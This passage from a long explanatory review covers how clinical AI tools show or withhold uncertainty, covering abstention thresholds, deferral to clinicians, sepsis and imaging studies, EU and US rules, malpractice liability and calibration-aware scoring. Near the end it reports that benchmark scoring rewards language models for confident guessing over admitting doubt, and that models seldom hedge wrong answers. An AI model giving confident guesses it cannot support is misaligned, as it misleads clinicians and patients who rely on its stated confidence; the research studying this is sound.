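| 90% | 50% | 2 | 4.0% | 37 |

Raising the confidence threshold for showing an answer lowers the error rate among the answers shown, but each increase hides more right answers per wrong answer than the last. Moving the threshold from 80% to 90% hides three more wrong answers and 17 more right ones. No threshold would help with a tool that reports 85% confidence for every suggestion, because it would either show all the answers or withhold them all.

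One way to choose a confidence threshold is to set a maximum error rate, such as 8%, and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. Another is to compare the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of handing over the case. This approach goes back to work by the engineer C. K. Chow, which Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) treat as the origin of the field in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as handing over the case, and confidence is calibrated, the tool should answer only when its confidence is above 90%, because 10 × (1 − confidence) is then less than 1.

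*Computer-aided diagnosis system for predicting deeply invasive colorectal cancer* describes a system that classified 89.1% of 303 lesions correctly. Its confidence was high for 193 of them (63.7%), and it classified 95.3% of those correctly, compared with 78.2% of the rest. Withholding the other 110 answers would have hidden about 24 of its 33 errors, along with 86 correct answers.

### Confidence thresholds, auditors and learning to defer

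A tool that holds back predictions when the model's confidence is below a threshold will still display confident mistakes, such as a 94% probability of a heart attack for a patient who has a torn aorta.

An auditor is a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong. Its developers train it on the first model's past answers, and it might learn, for example, that the first model often fails when pain runs through to the back. It could then withhold the 94%. But it needs enough past errors to learn from, and there are few for rare conditions.

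Neither method necessarily considers whether the doctor would do better. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about one patient and the doctor 50%, while for a second patient the model is 85% likely to be right and the doctor 95%. An 80% threshold withholds the model's answer in the first case, where it would have helped, and shows it in the second, where it could mislead the doctor. Learning to defer avoids this by using records of past human decisions to model where people do better than the tool, which then leaves only those cases to the doctor.

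Bondi and colleagues used a simple version of this approach to detect animals in wildlife photographs. They handed an image to a human when the model's score fell within a set range, which they chose to maximise overall accuracy while limiting how many images people had to review. About 1% of the images were handed over, and the model was right on 57.7% of those.

A language model can also ask for the missing information before it answers or hands the case over. But *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that models good at diagnosis do not necessarily abstain when they should.

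### Simulations on recorded decisions

Most studies of abstention have used past cases. Researchers collect answers from the AI and from clinicians separately, then calculate how accurate various combinations would have been.

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) held back an AI's uncertain predictions about acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure. Nine physicians and the AI had checked 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients for signs of ARDS. The researchers counted the AI as uncertain when the probability it gave for ARDS was between 35.7% and 64.3%.

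The AI was uncertain about 20.8% of the X-rays, and on these physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. Physicians said they were uncertain about only 5.6% of X-rays, and on these the AI was right 79.4% of the time and physicians 62.6%. It therefore helped for either one to hand its uncertain cases to the other.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
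| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
| Physician first, AI decides if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI first, physician decides if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 100 |
| Physician first, second physician decides if the AI disagrees | 87.1% | 123 |

Letting the AI go first was nearly as accurate as the best strategies and needed far fewer readings. Its advantage over the AI alone was about 2.1 points, which came from a 10.2-point difference on 20.8% of the cases. With so few patients, a gain of this size is uncertain.

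This strategy also means that no physician questions the AI's reading in most cases. The published averages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 9% of the X-rays it decided alone, or about 7 errors per 100 X-rays overall. The strategy makes about 13 errors per 100 in total, so more than half would be on images that no physician had checked for ARDS.

Google's CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a learning-to-defer system for medical images. It compared past AI scores and clinicians' opinions with confirmed diagnoses to learn at which scores the clinicians had been more reliable. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two human readers, without missing more cancers. This result was also calculated from recorded decisions, so it doesn't show how clinicians would respond when the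 tool deferred to them.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested auditor models, which hide predictions that are likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. One task was to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and the other was to predict at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than one who did not.

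| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician shown every prediction | Clinician with the best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions was better than showing them all when clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. An auditor beat every alternative only for discharge predictions in Nashville. In Boston, clinicians predicting returns would have done better without the tool.

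The clinicians' original decisions were real, but Brown and colleagues simulated their responses to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they did. In those cases, they always accepted its prediction for patients who were elderly, had several illnesses, took several medicines or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for other patients. These rules don't depend on whether the prediction was right, so the simulated clinicians followed poor advice as readily as good advice, which is bound to make an auditor look useful. Real clinicians may be more selective.

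### Tools used on patients

AI4CRP, a Dutch system that classifies small polyps during colonoscopy, gives a confidence value with each answer. Van der Zander, Schreuder and colleagues studied its use on patients in *Artificial intelligence for characterization of diminutive colorectal polyps* (2024) and also tested a "self-critical" version that left out low-confidence answers. This version performed considerably better than the one that always answered. But leaving out low-confidence answers will raise the score of any tool whose confidence tracks its errors, and the endoscopist still has to diagnose the polyps left out. Endoscopists did not perform significantly better after seeing the answers from AI4CRP and a commercial system.

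*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. COMPOSER abstains when a case is unfamiliar, rather than when its prediction is close to 50%. It uses conformal prediction to compare each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because many test results are missing, it labels the case "indeterminate" and calculates no risk.

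In tests on records from two health systems, COMPOSER gave this label to roughly 20% of time periods for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with sepsis. In intensive care at the second system, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. The share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If both measures count the same alarms, COMPOSER must also have raised about 84% fewer true alarms. Many of the missing true alarms may have been repeats for the same patients, since COMPOSER still detected over 90% of patients with sepsis at least once. It also differed from the ordinary network in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

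The San Diego hospitals introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's risk was high, it alerted the nurse, who could notify a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the two years before the introduction with 1,152 from the five months after.

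| | Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) |
| Observed afterwards | 9.5% |

The reported fall in mortality was 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives, but mortality was only 0.8 points lower than before. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model that adjusted for season, patient numbers and how ill patients were, and estimated that deaths would otherwise have risen. That estimate may be right, since the five months ran through winter, when sepsis is deadlier, but more than half of the reported fall depends on it.

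The hospitals did not randomise patients, and no department went without the alert during those months. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Staff also received training and feedback on sepsis, which alone could have improved care. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. This is consistent with a real benefit, but nurses may have chosen that option for the most obviously ill patients. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics.

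The study can't show whether abstention contributed to any lives COMPOSER saved, because no patients had the same alert without the "indeterminate" label. The alert appeared only for high-risk patients, so a nurse who saw no alert couldn't tell from that alone whether the patient was at low risk or the model had abstained. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how users should treat the two differently. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that uses a language model when the risk score falls in a range where alarms are seldom right. The language model assesses sepsis alongside other conditions that could explain the patient's illness.

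### How people respond when the tool gives no answer

The simulations assume that a doctor who gets no answer from the tool will decide as she would have without it. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 online volunteers, who looked for animals in 80 photographs that the model had deferred. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about half of them. The figures in the bottom row follow from the published averages.

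| | Not told that the AI had deferred | Told that it had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction hidden | 58.4% right | 61.9% right |
| AI's prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Volunteers did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. They did about three points worse when they saw the doubtful prediction with a warning, which is roughly what an uncertainty display provides. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral message as a sign that the image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. If so, telling people that the AI has deferred encourages active scepticism better than withholding the prediction without saying so.

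Clinicians responded less well in a larger experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the tool withheld the ones that were mostly wrong and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the tool withheld its prediction from the second group.

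| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the bad predictions stopped them from causing unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They missed them even though everyone had confirmed beforehand that a deferral meant neither yes nor no. They may have assumed that a condition was absent when the tool gave no prediction for it, or concentrated on the conditions the tool did mention. In the chest-pain case, a screen that gave probabilities for a heart attack and pneumonia but deferred on a torn aorta could make the doctor less likely to consider the tear.

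The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome named in advance, recovered almost completely. The comparison between the two randomised groups is more reliable, and it showed that withholding predictions clearly reduced unneeded treatments but made no difference to missed ones. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher when the tool deferred than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others, so training might help. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could account for the difference.

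The experiment also gave abstention an unrealistic advantage. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. In the colorectal cancer study, 78% of the low-confidence answers were right, so withholding them would have deprived doctors of much more correct advice.

### Whether people trust the remaining answers more

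Withholding uncertain predictions prevents doctors from over-relying on them. But if doctors learn that a tool does this, they may assume that the predictions it shows are right. Brown and colleagues warn that this could reinforce automation bias, especially if the patient population changes and the auditor screening the predictions becomes outdated and lets errors through.

Some extra trust would be justified when a tool withholds uncertain predictions, because the remaining ones are more accurate. In Jabbour's experiment, there was little sign that trust increased. On the predictions that both groups saw, which were about 91% accurate, clinicians made the right treatment decision 83% of the time when the tool withheld the uncertain ones and 81% when it showed everything. These averages combine the right predictions with the few wrong ones, and six cases give clinicians little time to become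 complacent.

Outside medicine, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention can change how people treat the advice they do receive. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or abstained at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. When the AI always advised them, self-rated experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, and abstention reduced this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement.

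Doctors probably resemble the self-rated experts, so abstention might make them more willing to accept good advice. But all the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. If doctors also became more willing to accept confident mistakes, such as the 94% for a heart attack, abstention would increase over-reliance on the errors it doesn't remove.

The colorectal cancer figures suggest how much this could matter. Suppose endoscopists who see all 303 answers correct 18 of the 33 wrong ones and reject no right ones, which leaves 15 wrong diagnoses. If the tool withheld its 110 doubtful answers, nine wrong answers would still be displayed. Endoscopists who kept checking at the same rate would correct about five of these, so they would make fewer errors overall if they misdiagnosed no more than ten of the 110 lesions they assessed alone. If they stopped checking,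 the limit would be five, so they would have to diagnose more than 95% of those lesions correctly. In the study, endoscopists correctly diagnosed 94.1% of all 303 lesions, and the ones the system found doubtful are probably harder for people too.

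## What clinicians ask for, what tools show and what the law requires

Researchers designed most of the displays in these experiments, but doctors at work have to use the one that came with the hospital's software. The manufacturer may have designed it to suit buyers, regulators or lawyers as much as to catch errors.

### What clinicians ask for

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six of the 14 wanted to see the level of certainty and the potential for bias. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals. Seven wanted explanations to be simple and optional, and five wanted clear graphics with minimal text.

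These wishes are compatible if the display is small. A percentage takes less time to read than a sentence, although a histogram of 50 predictions may not. The counts are rough because they show only how many people raised a theme. A nurse who never mentioned certainty might still have welcomed seeing it, and some of the six may have been mainly worried about bias.

The interviews can't show that seeing the model's certainty would change anyone's decisions. None of the 14 interviewees had used this kind of AI tool at work, and every prediction they saw in the exercise was correct, so they never had to decide whether to reject a wrong one. They could also ask for a feature without giving up the time and screen space it would take on a ward.

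Twelve of the 14 also said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. Similarly, clinicians' trust in the melanoma experiment depended heavily on whether they agreed with the AI and hardly at all on the certainty it displayed. A doctor may therefore want to see the model's confidence and still ignore it when the diagnosis looks right to her.

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey of Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, to which 47 of 105 replied. The table shows how many said each kind of information would help them to a high or somewhat high degree in judging how far to trust an AI's assessment.

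| Information | Share who said it would help |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning after its introduction | 83% |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74% |
| Who took part in developing it | 68% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 60% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

None of the reported survey questions was about the system's confidence in an individual case, so we can't tell from the survey how many radiologists would want to see it. But one respondent would trust the AI on easy cases and much less when the breast tissue was harder to assess. Information about the training data can't help radiologists decide which cases to trust the AI on, because it is the same for every patient. A radiologist's own sense of difficulty may not help much either, since an image that looks easy to her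 may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

The radiologists disagreed about the risk of over-reliance. About 30% thought it was low, nearly as many thought it was high, and 43% were uncertain. Some suggested in comments that inexperienced colleagues were at greater risk. That is true, but wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced readers in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

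Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, spoke to 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore who had used a marketed AI tool on patients' chest X-rays. The doctors wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and complained that it couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones or discuss a case as a radiologist would. Kuang and colleagues don't report any doctor asking how confident the tool was in individual cases.

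The clinic's workflow may explain this. A radiologist reported on every X-ray, usually within hours if the AI had marked it as abnormal, so a doctor who doubted the AI could wait for the report. The emergency doctor treating the man with chest pain has less time and would probably find the model's confidence more useful.

### Suspicion scores and confidence scores

The Singapore clinic used Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which displays a heat map over the X-ray and a table of the abnormalities it detects. Doctors found the heat map useful when it marked a single area, but one said that when it marked many, "the whole heat map lights up" and he could not make a decision. Mammography systems often show a risk score, marks on the image or both, according to Högberg and colleagues. COMPOSER, the sepsis tool in San Diego, alerted nurses only when a patient's risk was high.

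A risk or suspicion score is the model's estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong, while a confidence score is its estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. The two are the same for a strongly positive answer, but a very low suspicion score also means high confidence that nothing is wrong, as with the endoscopists' polyp score.

The threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal can separate them further. The clinic lowered this threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 so that the tool would miss fewer abnormalities. The next table shows how such a change affects the labels of four invented X-rays, assuming that the scores are calibrated probabilities, which a doctor can't take for granted.

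| Suspicion score | Label with threshold 0.15 | Chance the label is right | Label with threshold 0.10 | Chance the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Normal | 97% | Normal | 97% |
| 0.12 | Normal | 88% | Abnormal | 12% |
| 0.50 | Abnormal | 50% | Abnormal | 50% |
| 0.97 | Abnormal | 97% | Abnormal | 97% |

An X-ray with a 12% chance of an abnormality is probably normal, but the lower threshold changes its label to "abnormal". This can still be good policy, because missing a tumour is much worse than asking a radiologist to look at a healthy lung. But "abnormal" then covers X-rays with a 10% to 100% chance of an abnormality, and a doctor who sees only the label can't tell how likely an abnormality is within that range.

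The Singapore doctors noticed the effect and said the tool tended to "overcall". In tests with the lower threshold, it detected 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones. Over ten weeks in the clinic, it marked 410 of 587 X-rays (69.8%) as abnormal. If it was as accurate there as in the tests, about 64% of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal. That seems high for primary care, where many chest X-rays show nothing important. If 30% were abnormal, the tool should have marked only about 48%. It may therefore have raised more false alarms in practice than the tests suggested.

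Even a well-calibrated suspicion score doesn't show whether the X-ray is ambiguous or just unfamiliar to the model. Colours can add to the confusion. Three of the Australian clinicians wanted colour coding for how far a patient had deteriorated, so red would mean "very ill". Another tool might use red for "very unsure", and a nurse who works with both could easily misread one.

### What European and American rules require

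The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14, which covers human oversight, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it:

- to understand its capacities and limitations
- to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
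- to interpret the output correctly
- to disregard or override the output in any particular situation

Article 14 doesn't mention the system's confidence in an individual case. A manufacturer could present an uncertainty display as its way of complying, but it might also argue that training and a warning in the manual are enough. The evidence that awareness alone works is poor. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had all taken a course on AI, but planted errors still misled them.

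*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement is likely to be hard to enforce. The first criticism seems right for the chest-pain case, because the doctor has eight other patients and a manufacturer can't change that workload.

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, is closer to what the Swedish radiologists asked for. The version adopted in 2024 requires instructions that give the system's level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. It also requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. But the required accuracy figure describes the system as a whole. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, such an overall figure did not significantly change how often people followed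 wrong advice.

Neither article binds medical devices yet. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the previous date for medical devices as 2 August 2027. Lawmakers considered moving these devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime but kept them under both that regime and the EU's existing medical device rules.

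The requirements may also become narrower before they take effect. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already offers equivalent protection. Technical standards could make the duties more specific, and a standard on human oversight would be an obvious place to specify when a screen should show uncertainty. But by October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

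In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, which a tool could allow without displaying a probability. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also publishes non-binding guidance on decision support and AI-enabled devices. The guidance can't by itself oblige a manufacturer to show uncertainty for each case, but the FDA can set binding conditions for particular types of device.

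### Liability for overriding the AI

A doctor who overrides an AI may also worry about being sued. In November 2026, the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that such doctors may be more likely to lose malpractice cases. The main study behind it appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. The participants learned different things about the AI:

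| What participants learned about the brain scan | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had found, and 78.7% sided with the patient.

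These results give radiologists a legal reason to defer to AI. In the brain scan case, a radiologist who overrode a correct AI was much more likely to lose than one who had no AI, but a radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI was not. Accepting a false alarm rarely leads to a lawsuit, because it usually causes only an extra scan. Bernstein told Axios that he was concerned about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

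Real juries might decide differently from the study's participants, who read a short account and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate. There are also few legal precedents, according to Axios. But an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had similar results. Its participants judged it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation of standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not necessarily protect the physician.

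Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had overridden it. Nobody in these studies saw the AI's confidence in the individual case, but a low figure might have a similar effect. If the AI had flagged the bleed with 55% confidence, jurors would probably find it easier to forgive a radiologist who disagreed.

A high figure could have the opposite effect. Jurors might see overriding a 94% warning as reckless, and might readily excuse a doctor who followed a 94% suggestion that proved wrong. The third row of the table offers some support for this. If the AI seldom misses a bleed, jurors may conclude that any bleed it did miss was hard to see. Showing confidence could therefore make it legally safer to question low-confidence advice but riskier to question high-confidence advice, including a confident diagnosis of a heart attack in a man with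 a torn aorta.

The display could also become evidence against the doctor. Suppose she gives blood thinners on a 55% suggestion and the patient has a tear. If the hospital's software recorded the amber light, his lawyer can ask why she ignored it. Similarly, one of the Australian doctors expected data "in black and white" to count for more than anyone's intuition in disputes between clinical teams.

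Fear of this could lead her to scan patients she should treat. With the harms used earlier, she should give blood thinners when the probability of a heart attack is above 90%. If she doubles the 100 units of harm for a missed tear to allow for the risk of being sued, her threshold rises to 95%. She would then scan every patient for whom the tool shows 94%, even though the expected harm to the patient is 10 units from scanning and 6 from treating. A perfectly calibrated display can't prevent this, because she understands the probability but is weighing her own risk as well as the patient's.

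A change in workflow may protect doctors from blame better than a number on the screen. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up study, with 282 participants according to the medical journal publisher AJMC (2026), in which the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist dismissed. Some participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's feedback already visible, and others that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of those told about a single reading blamed the radiologist, compared with 53% of those told about two.

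Reading the scan first without AI may also reduce automation bias, so the legally safer practice could be safer for patients too. But it takes more of the radiologist's time, and saving time is one of the main reasons hospitals buy these tools.

Bettelheim reports that in November the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that it wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. A shield could make doctors less afraid to override the AI and could reduce unnecessary scans. But if it also covered doctors who followed a wrong suggestion without checking it, they would have one less reason to look at the amber light.

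## The trade-off between informative uncertainty and raw accuracy

A hospital comparing two clinical AI tools may find that the one with more useful uncertainty warnings is also wrong more often. To decide whether to accept that, the hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would lose.

Retraining a model to be better calibrated can make it less accurate by turning some right answers into wrong ones. Temperature scaling avoids this because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

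If the tool abstains when it is uncertain, the hospital also loses answers, including many correct ones. If the tool shows its uncertainty, clinicians may reject correct advice, as when the pharmacists rejected about two extra correctly filled bottles for every extra misfilled one they caught. A benchmark that tests the model alone can detect accuracy lost through retraining, but not advice that clinicians reject.

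### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose two models each assess 1,000 patients. Model A is right for 950 of them and never flags a case as uncertain. Model B is right for 920 and flags 150 cases as uncertain, including 60 of its 80 errors. Clinicians correct a tenth of the unflagged errors, accept all the unflagged right answers, and decide the flagged cases themselves, getting a share *q* of them right.

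| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a flag | 950 | 830 |
| Wrong answers without a flag | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, errors clinicians correct | 5 | 2 |
| Flagged cases | 0 | 150 |
| Correct final decisions | 955 | 832 + 150*q* |

The two teams each make 955 correct decisions when clinicians are right on 82% of the flagged cases. Model B is right on only 60% of those cases, so clinicians have to do much better than the model on them for the teams to tie. Team B makes 967 correct decisions if clinicians are right on 90% of the flagged cases, and 937 if they are right on 70%. Below 64%, clinicians would do better using model B without flags.

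Clinicians decide the flagged cases themselves, so Model B's answers in those cases don't affect the result. If the model were wrong on 130 of the 150 flagged cases, its overall accuracy would fall to 85%, but the team would do just as well. A hospital would therefore learn more from the number of unflagged errors than from the model's overall accuracy.

The tie at 82% depends on the other assumptions:

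| Change to the example | Accuracy needed on flagged cases for a tie |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Clinicians correct none of the unflagged errors | 80% |
| Clinicians correct half of the unflagged errors | 90% |
| The flags cover 40 of model B's 80 errors | 94% |
| The flags make clinicians reject 2% of the right answers without a flag | 93% |
| The flags fall on cases at random | Over 100%, so impossible |

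Flags are worth less to clinicians who already catch many errors without them. The result of the example is also very sensitive to whether clinicians become more cautious in general. In the pharmacist trial, the histogram made pharmacists reject about five percentage points more of the good bottles that the AI had approved. A similar increase in the example would make team B do worse than team A, even if clinicians got every flagged case right.

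When the teams tie, each makes 45 errors, but 27 of team B's are in cases its clinicians knew to be doubtful. They may be more likely to arrange a follow-up for those patients. But they also have to work through 150 cases themselves, which would take 25 hours at ten minutes each.

The hospital may not have to choose between the two models. If a developer could add flags to model A that caught more than 30 of its 50 errors while flagging no more than 150 cases, clinicians would do better with it than with model B.

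### Training a model for the team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that developers should train models to maximise the performance of the human and the AI together, even at some cost to the model's own accuracy. In their set-up, the user sees a recommendation with the model's confidence, then either accepts it or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and solving the task costs *λ* points in effort. A user who is right with probability *a* should accept the recommendation when:

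Confidence ≥ *a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

In the main experiments, *a* was 1, *λ* was 0.5 and *β* was 1, so users accepted recommendations when the model's confidence was at least 75%. They ignored the model when its confidence was lower, so its accuracy in those cases didn't matter, as with model B's flagged cases.

Bansal and colleagues trained some models for accuracy in the usual way and others to maximise the team's expected score. The table shows how the second method changed the results for simple linear models. The actual score is what the simulated team would have earned from its decisions.

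| Data | Accuracy with usual training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected score | Change in actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 88.1% | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Credit risk (German) | 75.4% | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Artificial data built to illustrate the argument | 85.8% | −16.5 points | +0.102 | +0.061 |

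On all four real datasets, the actual score fell. It also fell on all four when the researchers used small neural networks.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in machine learning, where improving one measure can make another worse. The expected score is also flawed because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients. If its reported confidence is 80%, its expected score is 0.36 points per patient. If its reported confidence is 100%, the expected score rises to 0.60, even though the user accepts the same recommendations and earns 0.60 on average either way.

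The researchers also searched all the linear models that could be fitted to simplified, two-feature versions of the data. Models chosen for their actual score beat the usual ones on some of the real datasets, but by 0.007 points at most. The argument is therefore right in principle, but these experiments give very little evidence that applying it would help much in practice.

The experiments used only simulated users, who always followed the threshold. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the gain in expected score was 0.127 when users were right 80% of the time, about twice the gain with perfect users. The gain disappeared when the penalty for a wrong decision was 5 points, which is a bad sign for medicine. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident recommendation could be dangerous in real use, because a model can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

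### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers have a reason to build model A even if clinicians would do better with model B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting doubt. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

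They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and taking off *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The rule can reverse the ranking of the two invented models:

| Threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B, answers everything | Model B, says "I don't know" in flagged cases |
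|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 950 | 920 | 830 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | 840 | 810 |
| 80% | 4 | 750 | 600 | 750 |
| 90% | 9 | 500 | 200 | 650 |

Under ordinary scoring, model B loses 90 points by showing its uncertainty. With a 90% threshold, it gains 450 points and beats model A. The doctor treating the man with chest pain uses the same threshold for giving blood thinners. A hospital could score tools with thresholds based on its own estimates of harm, although Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harms differ so much between uses.

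*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out essential context and the models answered it instead of asking for clarification, only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or noted the gap.

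### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can change the reward during training as well as the test. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give an answer and a confidence *c*, using this reward:

Reward = *r* − (*c* − *r*)², where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². This increases with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and state its probability honestly. The *r* at the start of the reward is needed because a reward for accurate confidence alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

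Damani and colleagues proved that calibration need not reduce accuracy under this reward. But the proof describes the best possible model, which real training may not reach. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on three small models and found larger losses in accuracy. The table compares accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in both studies.

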